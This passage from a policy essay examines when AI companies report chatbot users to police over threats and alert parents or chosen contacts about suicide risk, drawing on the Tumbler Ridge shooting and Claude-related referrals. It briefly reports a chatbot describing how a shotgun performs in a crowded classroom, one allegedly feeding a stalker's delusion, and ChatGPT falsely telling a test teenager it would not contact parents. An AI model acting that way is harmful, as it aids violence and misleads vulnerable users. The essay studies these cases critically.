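Anthropic's wording is looser. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026 and quoted by Constantin, allows it to share personal data with police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent, and a threat to a building is enough. Anthropic also has a narrower statement for emergencies, which TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) summarises as allowing disclosure to prevent death or serious physical injury. Disclosure is optional under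 both texts. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that Anthropic's policies don't specify who decides, how quickly or by what threshold.

Google, Meta and Microsoft rely mostly on general rules that they wrote for email, search and social media:

| Company | Key words | Do these words require the harm to be near? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Yes |
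| Anthropic | "good faith"; "serious harm to any person or to property" | No |
| Google | "good-faith belief" that sharing is needed for the safety of users or the public | No |
| Meta | "genuine risk of physical harm"; for its AI, "based on our assessment" | No |
| Microsoft | "good faith" belief that sharing helps prevent loss of life or serious injury | No |

A "good faith" standard protects the company more than the user because it requires only that the reviewer honestly believed the threat. A reviewer who sincerely mistakes a joke for a plan has met that standard. An outsider with access to the conversation could at least argue that the threat was not credible.

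### How OpenAI's standard changed

OpenAI has reworded its standard several times since June 2025:

| Date | Key words | What else OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI later described it | "credible and imminent planning" | – |
| August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | It "may refer" such cases |
| February 2026 | "imminent and credible risk" | The user need not discuss the target, means and timing |
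| April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" |

The February wording comes from a letter that O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister. The biggest change is from "planning" to "risk". Reviewers who look for planning need the user to have written down some of the plan, but a person can be a risk without having told ChatGPT whom they will attack or when. The change from "may refer" in August to "we notify" in April also matters, although OpenAI can rewrite that promise at any time.

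O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria. That suggests the company lowered its threshold after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account but before the killings. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. If both statements are right, the account may have met the new criteria for some time without anyone rechecking it. Canada's AI minister evidently saw this problem. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Any company that lowers its threshold should reassess previously flagged messages without being asked.

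### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a referral

According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), OpenAI's systems flagged the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, several times in June 2025. Reviewers considered whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. Some employees feared real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI decided that the conversations fell short of "credible and imminent planning". It banned the account but did not contact the police.

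The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it didn't catch the attacker. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found the account only after police announced the attacker's name.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then died by suicide. Dominican Republic Post cites reports that ChatGPT had described how a shotgun performs in a crowded classroom, but doesn't date the exchange. If it took place on the second account, the reviewers in June 2025 couldn't have seen it.

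According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and came away disappointed, and the justice minister threatened new legislation. In the letter that followed two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting police to the account, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

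The dispute has since moved to access to the attacker's conversations. In September, British Columbia's attorney general announced the province's lawsuit against OpenAI and said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (Brandon Sun, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In October, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring in the attack, but they have not yet proved the allegation in court.

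Until an independent body reads the June conversations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI misjudged them or applied a bad standard correctly. The internal disagreement suggests the case was close. No one knows what the police would have done with a referral, either. They might have found weapons in the home, or closed the file after speaking to a teenager who denied everything.

### San Francisco: a referral and no charge

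On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Brinsa takes these details from The San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report.

The man told the Standard he had been joking. As of 4 September, the police had neither arrested nor charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's safeguards had worked as intended.

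That is a fair description of the decision to report. The user had named a real person and claimed to own a gun, and a reviewer had no way to check that claim. Threats to the company were also real. Brinsa mentions that a few days later, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

The delay of nearly four days between the message and the call is harder to defend. If Anthropic believed that the man might start shooting, it should have called on Friday. If reviewers first saw the message on Tuesday morning, the company has a staffing problem at weekends. Anthropic may also have spent the time checking who he was, which would be reasonable if it did not think the threat was imminent.

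### Florida: a referral, an arrest and a felony charge

On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" her county sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she added that she owned a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's reviewers read the flagged messages because they were so severe, then told the police.

Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary". Court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. She had a court-appointed lawyer and a first hearing set for 2 November. Brinsa's account of 1 December mentions no plea or verdict, so the charge remains unproven.

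According to TechSpot, the law applies only if the writer sends the threat in a way that lets another person view it. A paper diary in a drawer presumably wouldn't qualify. Claude conversations might, because Anthropic's staff can read them. If so, the company's safety review would help turn a private outburst into a crime. Her lawyer could argue that she didn't expect anyone to read what she wrote, and a court may have to decide whether that matters.

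Anthropic knew much the same about the Florida user as about the San Francisco user. Both had named a target and claimed to have a gun. One later explained himself to a journalist, and the other faces a felony charge. Anthropic could decide whether to report them, but the police, prosecutors and local law determined what happened next.

### What "imminent" leaves out

About eight months passed between the Tumbler Ridge ban and the killings. Suppose a reviewer in June 2025 had somehow known that the user would attack a school the following February. If "imminent" means within hours or days, the threat would still not have been imminent, and the company would not have told the police. Imminence in that sense is therefore the wrong test for deciding whether to report a threat.

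Requiring a threat to be imminent is supposed to keep the police as a last resort. Only the police can stop an attack that is hours away, but if it is months away, a family, a school or a doctor may be able to help, and the company can wait for better evidence.

That reasoning fails once the company bans the user. After OpenAI banned the attacker's first account, it could no longer see what they were doing there, and it did not know about the second. A company that bans someone and waits for the threat to become imminent will probably not see when it does. It also can't call the user's school or doctor, because it usually doesn't know which ones to call. So in June 2025, OpenAI could either tell the police or tell nobody.

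OpenAI's current standard still uses the word "imminent", yet O'Leary says the June account would now meet it. OpenAI must be reading the word loosely, perhaps as "could happen at any time". That is a better test, but users who read "imminent" in its ordinary sense will expect OpenAI to report fewer people than it does. Outsiders can't be sure what OpenAI means by the word without seeing its criteria for reviewers, which are unpublished.

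Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one, and that distinction applies here too. The San Francisco user named a target and a weapon but, by his own account, meant nothing by it. The Tumbler Ridge user gave reviewers no plan they thought credible and imminent, but went on to kill eight people. A company that judged danger by how explicit a threat was would wrongly rank the San Francisco user as the more dangerous of the two.

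### What a lower bar would cost in case B

Reviewers could meet several versions of the threat to Daniel in case B, and how many they refer depends on where the company sets the bar:

| What the reviewer reads | Strictly imminent | Signs of preparation, no date needed | Any threat to a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have the gun and he locks up at nine tonight" | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| Weeks of anger at Daniel, questions about his shifts and about buying a gun | No | Refer | Refer |
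| "I'm going to kill Daniel", after Daniel moved a deadline | No | No | Refer |
| A frightened user who can't stop picturing hurting Daniel and begs for help | No | No | Perhaps |
| A screenwriter researching how a killer would follow Daniel | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Under the test in the middle column, a company would tell the police about the user whom a strict test misses, but not about the office worker. It could still report the screenwriter, because research for a script can look like preparation. Under the test in the last column, it would report someone over a bad day at work.

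A hypothetical example illustrates the downside. Suppose reviewers confirm 1,000 threats like case B in three months, each from a different person. Two hundred of the threats pass the strict test, and 40 of the people who made them would attack. Only 20 of the other 800 people would.

| | People referred | Would attack | Would not | Harmless people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bar | 200 | 40 | 160 | 4 |
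| Added by referring everyone else | 800 | 20 | 780 | 39 |

If the police stop half of the attackers they visit, then under the strict bar they visit eight harmless people for each attack prevented. Among the people added by the lower bar, they visit 78. The overall average is about 31, so it understates how much worse the additional referrals are. A company considering a lower bar should therefore look at the cases it would add and ignore the average.

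Whether 78 visits are too many depends on how the police conduct them. Most people would accept 78 awkward conversations with a polite officer to save Daniel's life. Armed raids are harder to justify, since some of them will end in an injury, a lost job or a charge like the one in Florida. A lower bar for reporting is therefore easier to defend if the police respond more gently when the danger isn't immediate. A civil libertarian may reject the calculation altogether and argue that someone who has committed no crime has a right to be left alone.

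The benefits are as uncertain as the harms. OpenAI says its referrals, more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that it supported this claim with links to two news stories and gave no figures for arrests or charges. One of the clearer examples, which is similar to case B, comes from OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. It describes a man who allegedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. The referral may well have saved her life, although the arrest alone doesn't show that he would have carried out the plans.

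OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police now affects more people than governments' emergency requests for user data do. OpenAI made about 67 referrals a month in the third quarter, whereas it received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about five a month.

I would set the bar at credible signs of preparation, with no date required.

 "Imminent" would still have a use, as the test for whether staff should telephone the police at once or ask a second reviewer first.

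### What the police receive

A referral can contain anything from a one-line summary to the whole conversation. In San Francisco, Anthropic told officers that the user "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The parts of the chat quoted in newspapers are only about Amodei. Unless the user also threatened the rest of the staff, the summary exaggerated the threat, and the officers couldn't check it without the transcripts.

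Extracts from a conversation can also mislead. OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities allege that for two months he told ChatGPT about plans to murder his son, who is eight, and to attack the police. They held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

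If the lawyer is right about that, investigators are missing the assistant's half of the conversation. Suppose the user in case B wrote, "Yes, at nine, by the back door." Without the assistant's messages, investigators couldn't tell whether the user was answering "When will you do it?" or "When does the killer arrive in your second act?"

Sending the entire log would solve that problem, but it may also expose months of chats about the user's health, marriage and immigration status, as well as other people's secrets. A sensible referral would contain the threatening passage with both sides of the exchange, enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of it, and anything that suggests the user was joking or writing fiction. The police can seek a warrant for the rest. The referral should also include Daniel's full name, if the company has it, so that the police can identify and warn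 him.

None of the standards above commits the company to warning Daniel directly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's staff reviewed a stalker's account containing the names of people he was targeting, and warned none of them.

### Finding the user, and reports in another person's name

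The police also need to know where the user is. The company may have a billing address, an address the user typed, or only an IP address. In November 2026 a man in South Korea told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. They used the IP address to find out who he was and where he lived, according to *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026).

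A South Korean man typed a bomb threat to Claude on 24 November, and officers arrived at his home on 2 December with a tactical unit standing by. They found no explosives, and he said he had been joking because Claude's answers annoyed him. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the police closed the case, though a Korean broadcaster cited by 林 and 杨 said they were still considering whether a threat typed only to a chatbot is punishable. The eight-day delay would have given a real bomber time to act. Direct contacts between companies and national police forces, like those OpenAI promised Canada, should shorten such delays.

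Everyone in a shared house may use the same IP address, and a virtual private network can make a user in Leeds appear to be in Lisbon. Billing addresses go out of date, so if the user in case B moved out last year, the police could arrive at the home of a family who have never heard of the user or Daniel.

Someone could also deliberately use a company's report to send police to an enemy's home. A hoaxer could open a free account in the enemy's name, type the enemy's address and threaten to shoot somebody. If the company's reviewer believes the threat and reports it, the police will probably trust the report more than an anonymous call because it comes from a well-known company. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead an unarmed man at his front door after a hoax call prompted by a quarrel between gamers. The man had no part in the quarrel, but he lived at an old address that one of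 the gamers had given out.

A company can make such hoaxes harder by checking the typed address against the payment details and IP address, and by looking at the age of the account. It should also tell the police which details it has verified and which the user only typed. These checks work badly against someone who uses the victim's real account. In case C, the violent partner could pick up the tablet and type a threat, and every detail would match the user who is hiding from him.

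### When the company is the target

Two of the three Anthropic referrals described here, in San Francisco and South Korea, were about threats to Anthropic. Being the target should not prevent the company from reporting a threat, because it has a duty to protect its staff and anybody who receives a death threat may call the police.

But the reviewer then works for the person under threat, so they are likely to find the threat more credible than a stranger would, and may not want to be the one who dismissed it. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor quoted by Common Dreams, has some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also expects that as AI companies "become more hated", they will feel more pressure to report people who don't deserve it.

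Critics of Anthropic have another reason to worry, because the company advertised for an intelligence specialist to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism", according to an American Prospect investigation relayed by Common Dreams. Large companies often monitor protests near their offices, and the advertisement doesn't show that anyone searched Claude conversations for activists. Still, a user who tells Claude that they hate Anthropic would want assurance that the security team can't read the chat.

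When a user threatens Anthropic, the company should ask whether it would have reported the same words about a shop assistant. To judge this honestly, it could send such threats to an outside reviewer who applies the ordinary criteria, and could publish a separate count of those it reports to the police. In an emergency, it should call the police first and consult the reviewer afterwards. Whenever it reports such a threat, it should include the transcript so that officers don't have to rely on a summary written by the target.

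### Prosecutors, British Columbia and the critics of reporting

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letter, including all five of New York City's district attorneys. They want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. They also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

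The option of a crisis team is good, since it offers a gentler response for people who are dangerous mainly because they are ill. Under another of the group's proposals, the chatbot would switch to a crisis protocol once a user had mentioned guns and shown violent intent, and the user couldn't undo this by explaining that the conversation was role play. This would stop an attacker from passing off a real plan as fiction, but it would also leave writers like the screenwriter in case B with no way to correct a mistake.

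British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has argued that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the killings and that companies shouldn't decide alone whether to report such concerns. Giansante agrees and wants a legal duty, comparing AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering. The comparison supports her point about accountability, but Takáts (2011) argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that heavy fines for failing to report lead banks to report far too much, which makes the useful reports harder to find. A law that punished AI companies only for failing to report attackers would push them to report too much as well, and the extra reports would send officers to people's homes.

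Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer who opposes forcing companies to build surveillance systems, calls compulsory reporting an "extraordinarily difficult" question, especially for companies that don't already screen chats for threats. A duty to report what staff happen to find is much milder than a duty to search, but it could discourage companies from looking, since a company that never reads its users' conversations would have nothing to report.

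Owen and Hayes warn against making reporting the main remedy, which they think raises privacy and constitutional problems and distracts from how companies design their chatbots. They prefer compulsory risk assessments, published safety plans and an independent regulator. The reported exchange about the shotgun supports their view, because a model that refused to answer would have withheld the help without anyone reading the conversation or calling the police. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction, announcing in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end conversations with users who remain fixated on hurting someone.

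Better design wouldn't have alerted anyone to the danger in Tumbler Ridge, though. Users can look up facts that ChatGPT refuses to give, so refusing to say when Daniel's shop closes doesn't make him safer. In the few conversations where a reviewer finds a credible threat, someone still has to decide whether to call the police, and at present a company employee makes that decision.

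## Alerts to parents, chosen contacts and emergency services about suicide risk

A company employee who finds a credible threat to Daniel can call the police. If the same employee finds the user in case A thinking of suicide, with a home address in the chat, OpenAI's stated practice suggests they wouldn't call. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, given the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. It doesn't appear to have announced a change for adults since. Instead, it relies on helplines and, if the user has arranged it, an alert to someone they know.

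### Why companies treat danger to oneself differently

Privacy alone can't explain the difference, because the user in case B also typed into a private chat. The cases differ in who is at risk if the company tells no one. In case B it is Daniel, who never agreed to be put at risk to protect someone else's privacy. In case A it is the user, whose own privacy the company is protecting and who could choose to give it up. That is a good reason to ask the user for permission to alert someone, but a weaker reason to do nothing.

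The argument that adults may make decisions about their own lives, including terrible ones, is weaker in a suicidal crisis because the crisis is often short. Seiden (1978), in *Where Are They Now?*, followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, so most of them can't have had a settled wish to die. Autonomy is a better argument for leaving alone someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years, has no plan tonight and talks to a chatbot to get through the evening. After a police visit, that person might stop talking to the chatbot and have nowhere else to talk.

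ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. He based that number on a rough share of the world's suicides, not on a count of conversations. A month later, OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If both estimates are right, sending police to all of those users would mean about 800 visits for each death, and some of the deaths would still happen.

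### What welfare checks and hospitals do to people

The most convincing reason for caution is that a welfare check can hurt the person it is meant to save. Responders go to the door, talk to the person and may take them to hospital against their will. In much of the United States, the responders are armed police. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings records signs of mental illness in roughly one in five of the people killed. It doesn't show how many welfare checks end peacefully, so it can't be used to calculate the risk per visit, and there appear to be no randomised trials of welfare checks.

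Researchers know more about what happens after people leave psychiatric hospitals. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 100 studies and found 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years after discharge, with a much higher rate in the first three months. But hospitals admit the people at greatest risk, so these deaths don't show that admission increased the risk.

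*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids that problem. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the doctor who evaluates a person for involuntary hospitalisation is assigned almost at random, and some doctors admit more readily than others. Among people whom some doctors would admit and others would not, admission roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The method can't measure the effect on people whom every doctor would admit, and they may well benefit.

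*Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024) reports that hospitalization seemed to help some American veterans and harm others. It estimates that better decisions about whom to admit could prevent 16% of suicide attempts with 13% fewer admissions.

These results give companies reason to be wary of calling the police whenever a chat looks bad. Users whom a reviewer flags from their messages, but who have no clear suicide plan, probably resemble the borderline patients in Pennsylvania more than the obvious emergencies. But someone who has just swallowed a bottle of pills needs an ambulance, whether or not a psychiatrist would admit them to hospital.

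### How crisis lines decide

Crisis lines have dealt with this problem for decades. The US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline treats a caller as at imminent risk if the counsellor believes the caller will probably kill or seriously harm themselves soon unless somebody acts. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Draper, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes what the counsellor does next. The counsellor first tries to get the caller's cooperation, for example by asking them to give their pills to a flatmate. If that fails, the counsellor sends help without the caller's consent, because the policy puts saving the caller's life first.

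Fewer than 2% of calls to the line lead to an emergency dispatch, according to the federal agency that funds it. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to eight centres from people at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in about three-quarters of these calls and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter.

Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by transgender people, won't call emergency services without the caller's consent. It reasons that many callers fear the police or a locked ward and wouldn't call if the line could send help without their consent. Under this policy, a caller who passes out might die while a volunteer listens. But callers can find out the policy and choose a line that suits them. ChatGPT's users haven't had that choice, and most presumably don't know what OpenAI would do.

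A 988 counsellor can also keep talking to the person and ask whether the pills are in the room, while a company's reviewer can only read what the user has already typed. A company that copied the Lifeline's rule on dispatch without the conversation would skip the step that makes most dispatches unnecessary. It could come closer to the Lifeline's approach by offering to connect the user to a live counsellor from inside the chat.

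### Earlier attempts by social media

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis line, launched an app that scanned tweets for signs of distress and emailed followers of the person who wrote them. The people whose tweets it scanned hadn't agreed to this and didn't know about it. Critics pointed out that a bully could sign up to learn when a victim was weakest, and the charity withdrew the app after about nine days.

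From 2017, Facebook used software to score posts and live videos for suicide risk. Staff reviewed the most serious cases, and the company contacted local emergency services if the danger seemed imminent. Facebook's chief executive said in November 2018 that this had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

The law professor Mason Marks examined Facebook's system in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019). He distinguished predictions that doctors make from medical records, which health law covers, from predictions made by technology companies, which it mostly doesn't. Facebook was in effect running a health intervention that nobody outside the company had tested for safety. Marks warned that it could lead to confrontations with police and needless involuntary hospitalisation, and Cheon and colleagues now apply the same warning to AI companies. Police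 reports obtained by The New York Times in 2018 support this concern. In one case, a woman told officers that she wasn't suicidal but had to go to hospital for an evaluation anyway.

Facebook kept the system but doesn't appear to have published what happened to the people it reported, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 3,500 visits saved a life and how many frightened someone needlessly. An AI company that started calling emergency services would have almost no evidence to learn from Facebook, its largest predecessor.

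### How today's alerts work

In September 2025, OpenAI added alerts to its parental controls for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software looks for prompts that indicate serious self-harm concerns, and a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. The parent then gets an email, text or push notification with the kind of danger and links to support, but can't read the chat. OpenAI also tells parents if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. In August 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to eating disorders, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

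Trusted Contact does something similar for adults. OpenAI promised it in April 2026 and began releasing it on 7 May. The user must give the contact's email address and can add a phone number, and the contact then has a week to accept. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that a conversation goes to human review under this feature only after ChatGPT has told the user that the contact may be notified. The May announcement covered self-harm in general, but the help page now refers only to suicide, so the feature may not cover someone who cuts themselves without wanting to die.

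In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), the alerts are available to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in four countries and are due to reach the rest of the world by the end of the year. An earlier Instagram feature alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026).

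In the table, a dash means that the companies' descriptions cited here don't answer the question.

| | ChatGPT, parents | ChatGPT, trusted contact | Meta AI, parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious self-harm concerns, eating disorders, or a ban over violence | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Clear references to suicide or self-harm; unclear ones count too |
| Reviewer | Small trained team | Small trained team | A person checks every flagged chat |
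| What the recipient learns | The kind of danger, with links to support | That suicide came up, with a request to check in | That the teenager may be at risk, with expert tips |
| Speed | Under an hour, once the accounts are linked | OpenAI aims to review within an hour | – |
| Does the user know beforehand? | – | Yes | – |

The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta, like OpenAI, doesn't pass on the teenager's exact message.

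Google lets the user decide whether to contact a crisis hotline. *An update on our mental health work* describes a panel in Gemini that connects the user by call, text or chat with one touch and stays available for the rest of the conversation. Since 2025, Character.AI has sent parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager spent on the service and which characters the teenager talked to most. The email could reveal a habit, but it isn't a crisis alert. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025.

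### Do the alerts arrive?

The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and it is discouraging. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as four teenagers with explicit thoughts of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour, and no parent got an alert.

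In a longer test on two other accounts, the testers received four alerts over several weeks. The first two came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, before OpenAI launched its new mode for teenagers. The two after the launch came within the hour. The Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how severe a message is, but this is a guess based on four alerts. If it is correct, the flaw is serious, because a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis without their parents being alerted.

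According to *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026), OpenAI said some alerts were missing because it checks a parent's identity before completing a link, which can take several hours. Some of the test accounts were too new, but others had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, so the delay can't explain every failure.

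The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it is. Child psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, but a parent needs only one quick alert and perhaps a reminder, not an email for each prompt. The dozen new accounts and the text of the alerts that did arrive are better evidence of how well it works. Those alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent who reads one at breakfast can't tell whether their child wrote about suicide ten minutes ago or the previous evening.

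Alerts will reach few parents if few families link their accounts, however accurately the system detects risk. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warns that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The alerts also miss teenagers who register as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, some of which stated that the user was 13, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

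### When no parent answers

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September 2025, OpenAI promised that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm". Later that month, it said in *Introducing parental controls* that it was still working out the process. OpenAI's current help page describes notifying parents but doesn't mention contacting anyone else, so parents can't assume that it will.

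OpenAI can tell that it has sent a text to a parent, but not whether the parent, who may be asleep, has read it. A usable rule would need a reply button, a deadline such as 20 minutes, and a reviewer to decide whether the danger is immediate if the parent doesn't answer in time. If the family never linked accounts, the company may have no parent to contact and no address except one the teenager typed.

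### Case A with and without a chosen contact

Suppose the user in case A, whose chosen contact is their sister, writes at 11.40 on a Tuesday night, "I keep thinking about ending it. I'm at Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane." ChatGPT gives a helpline, says it may notify the sister and suggests how to start a conversation with her. If the user texts her now, the feature has worked before anyone reviews the chat. Otherwise a reviewer reads it, and at about 12.30 the sister gets a message that her sibling discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern.

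The sister doesn't learn whether the user has a suicide plan. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask plainly about suicide, to try another route or another trusted person if she gets no answer, and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. She knows where the user lives, so she can send an ambulance there. A friend whom the user knows only online might have no address to give, although OpenAI has one in its log. If the sister is asleep when the alert arrives, no one acts on it until morning.

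Two changes would help a good deal. The alert could include the time of the conversation and whether the reviewer thought the danger was immediate, neither of which reveals what the user wrote. OpenAI could also ask users, when they set up the feature, whether it may give their location to the contact or to an ambulance service in an emergency. Users can answer that question sensibly when they are not in crisis, and what happens in an emergency would then be their own choice.

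If the user hasn't nominated anyone, ChatGPT can still urge them to call a helpline, but it doesn't share the address with anyone. The people who would benefit most from an alert may be the least likely to set one up, because someone who hides suicidal thoughts from everybody may not want to nominate a person to hear about them. The 29-year-old woman in NPR's report had told her mother about poor sleep, anxiety and eventually depression, so her family knew that she was struggling. They didn't know that she was thinking of suicide, which they would have learned from an alert.

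OpenAI should make a narrow exception for adults without a contact. If a user writes that they have already taken an overdose or begun another attempt, and the company has a usable location, a reviewer should call an ambulance. The evidence against hospital admission in borderline cases has little bearing on someone who has just taken an overdose. If one in 10,000 of the estimated 1.2 million weekly users met that test, a rate chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would make 120 calls a week. That is about eight times its number of referrals over violence, but a company of its size could manage it. At the Lifeline's rate of 2%, it would make up to 24,000 calls a week.

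Some calls to emergency services would result from hoaxes meant to send responders to a stranger's address. A hoax would be less dangerous if the caller asked for an ambulance, where the local service allows it, and told the dispatcher that nobody had verified the message. In many American cities, the police would still come too.

### A teenager whose parent is the danger

One of the Institute's fictional teenagers is a 14-year-old whose mother is dead and who lives with an abusive father. She asks ChatGPT for a plan to end her life and writes, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The testers received no alert. The feature had failed, but the lack of an alert might have protected a real girl in her position from her father.

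If the alert had worked as designed, it would have gone to the father. He wouldn't see the chat, but he would know that his daughter had told a chatbot something about home, and he could demand to see her phone. OpenAI lets a teenager link only one parent at a time, so the system couldn't alert a second parent or an aunt instead. She could unlink the account, but OpenAI would notify him. The identity checks are meant to keep out unauthorized adults, so they wouldn't exclude her father.

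In another test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old whose account was linked to a parent's that it wouldn't contact parents. A teenager who believes that may describe abuse in detail and then learn about the alert from the parent.

A reviewer who reads that a teenager's linked parent is violent should be able to withhold the alert. The company would then need to alert someone else, such as a child protection service, or emergency services if the teenager may attempt suicide that night, and warn them that the home isn't safe. Letting teenagers name a second adult in advance, such as a grandparent or a school counsellor, would often be better than either.

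"My dad will kill me" is usually a figure of speech. If the phrase alone blocked an alert, many loving parents would never hear that their child was in danger, and teenagers would soon learn to type it to prevent alerts. The reviewer has to look for other signs that the parent is dangerous, such as past injuries or a description of what he did last time. If it's still unclear whether the parent is safe, the alert should go to someone else. Meta's rule of alerting the parent whenever a teenager's intent is unclear shouldn't be extended to this case, because doubt about whether a child is suicidal is a reason to tell a parent only if that parent is safe.

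### Wrong alerts and wrong recipients

OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert a parent when there is no danger, and thinks this is better than staying silent. This is probably right for a single alert. If a mother asks her son about suicide because he was writing an essay on Sylvia Plath, the conversation will be awkward, but asking doesn't put the idea into his head. After several false alarms, though, she may stop reading the alerts, and he may have moved to an app she doesn't know about.

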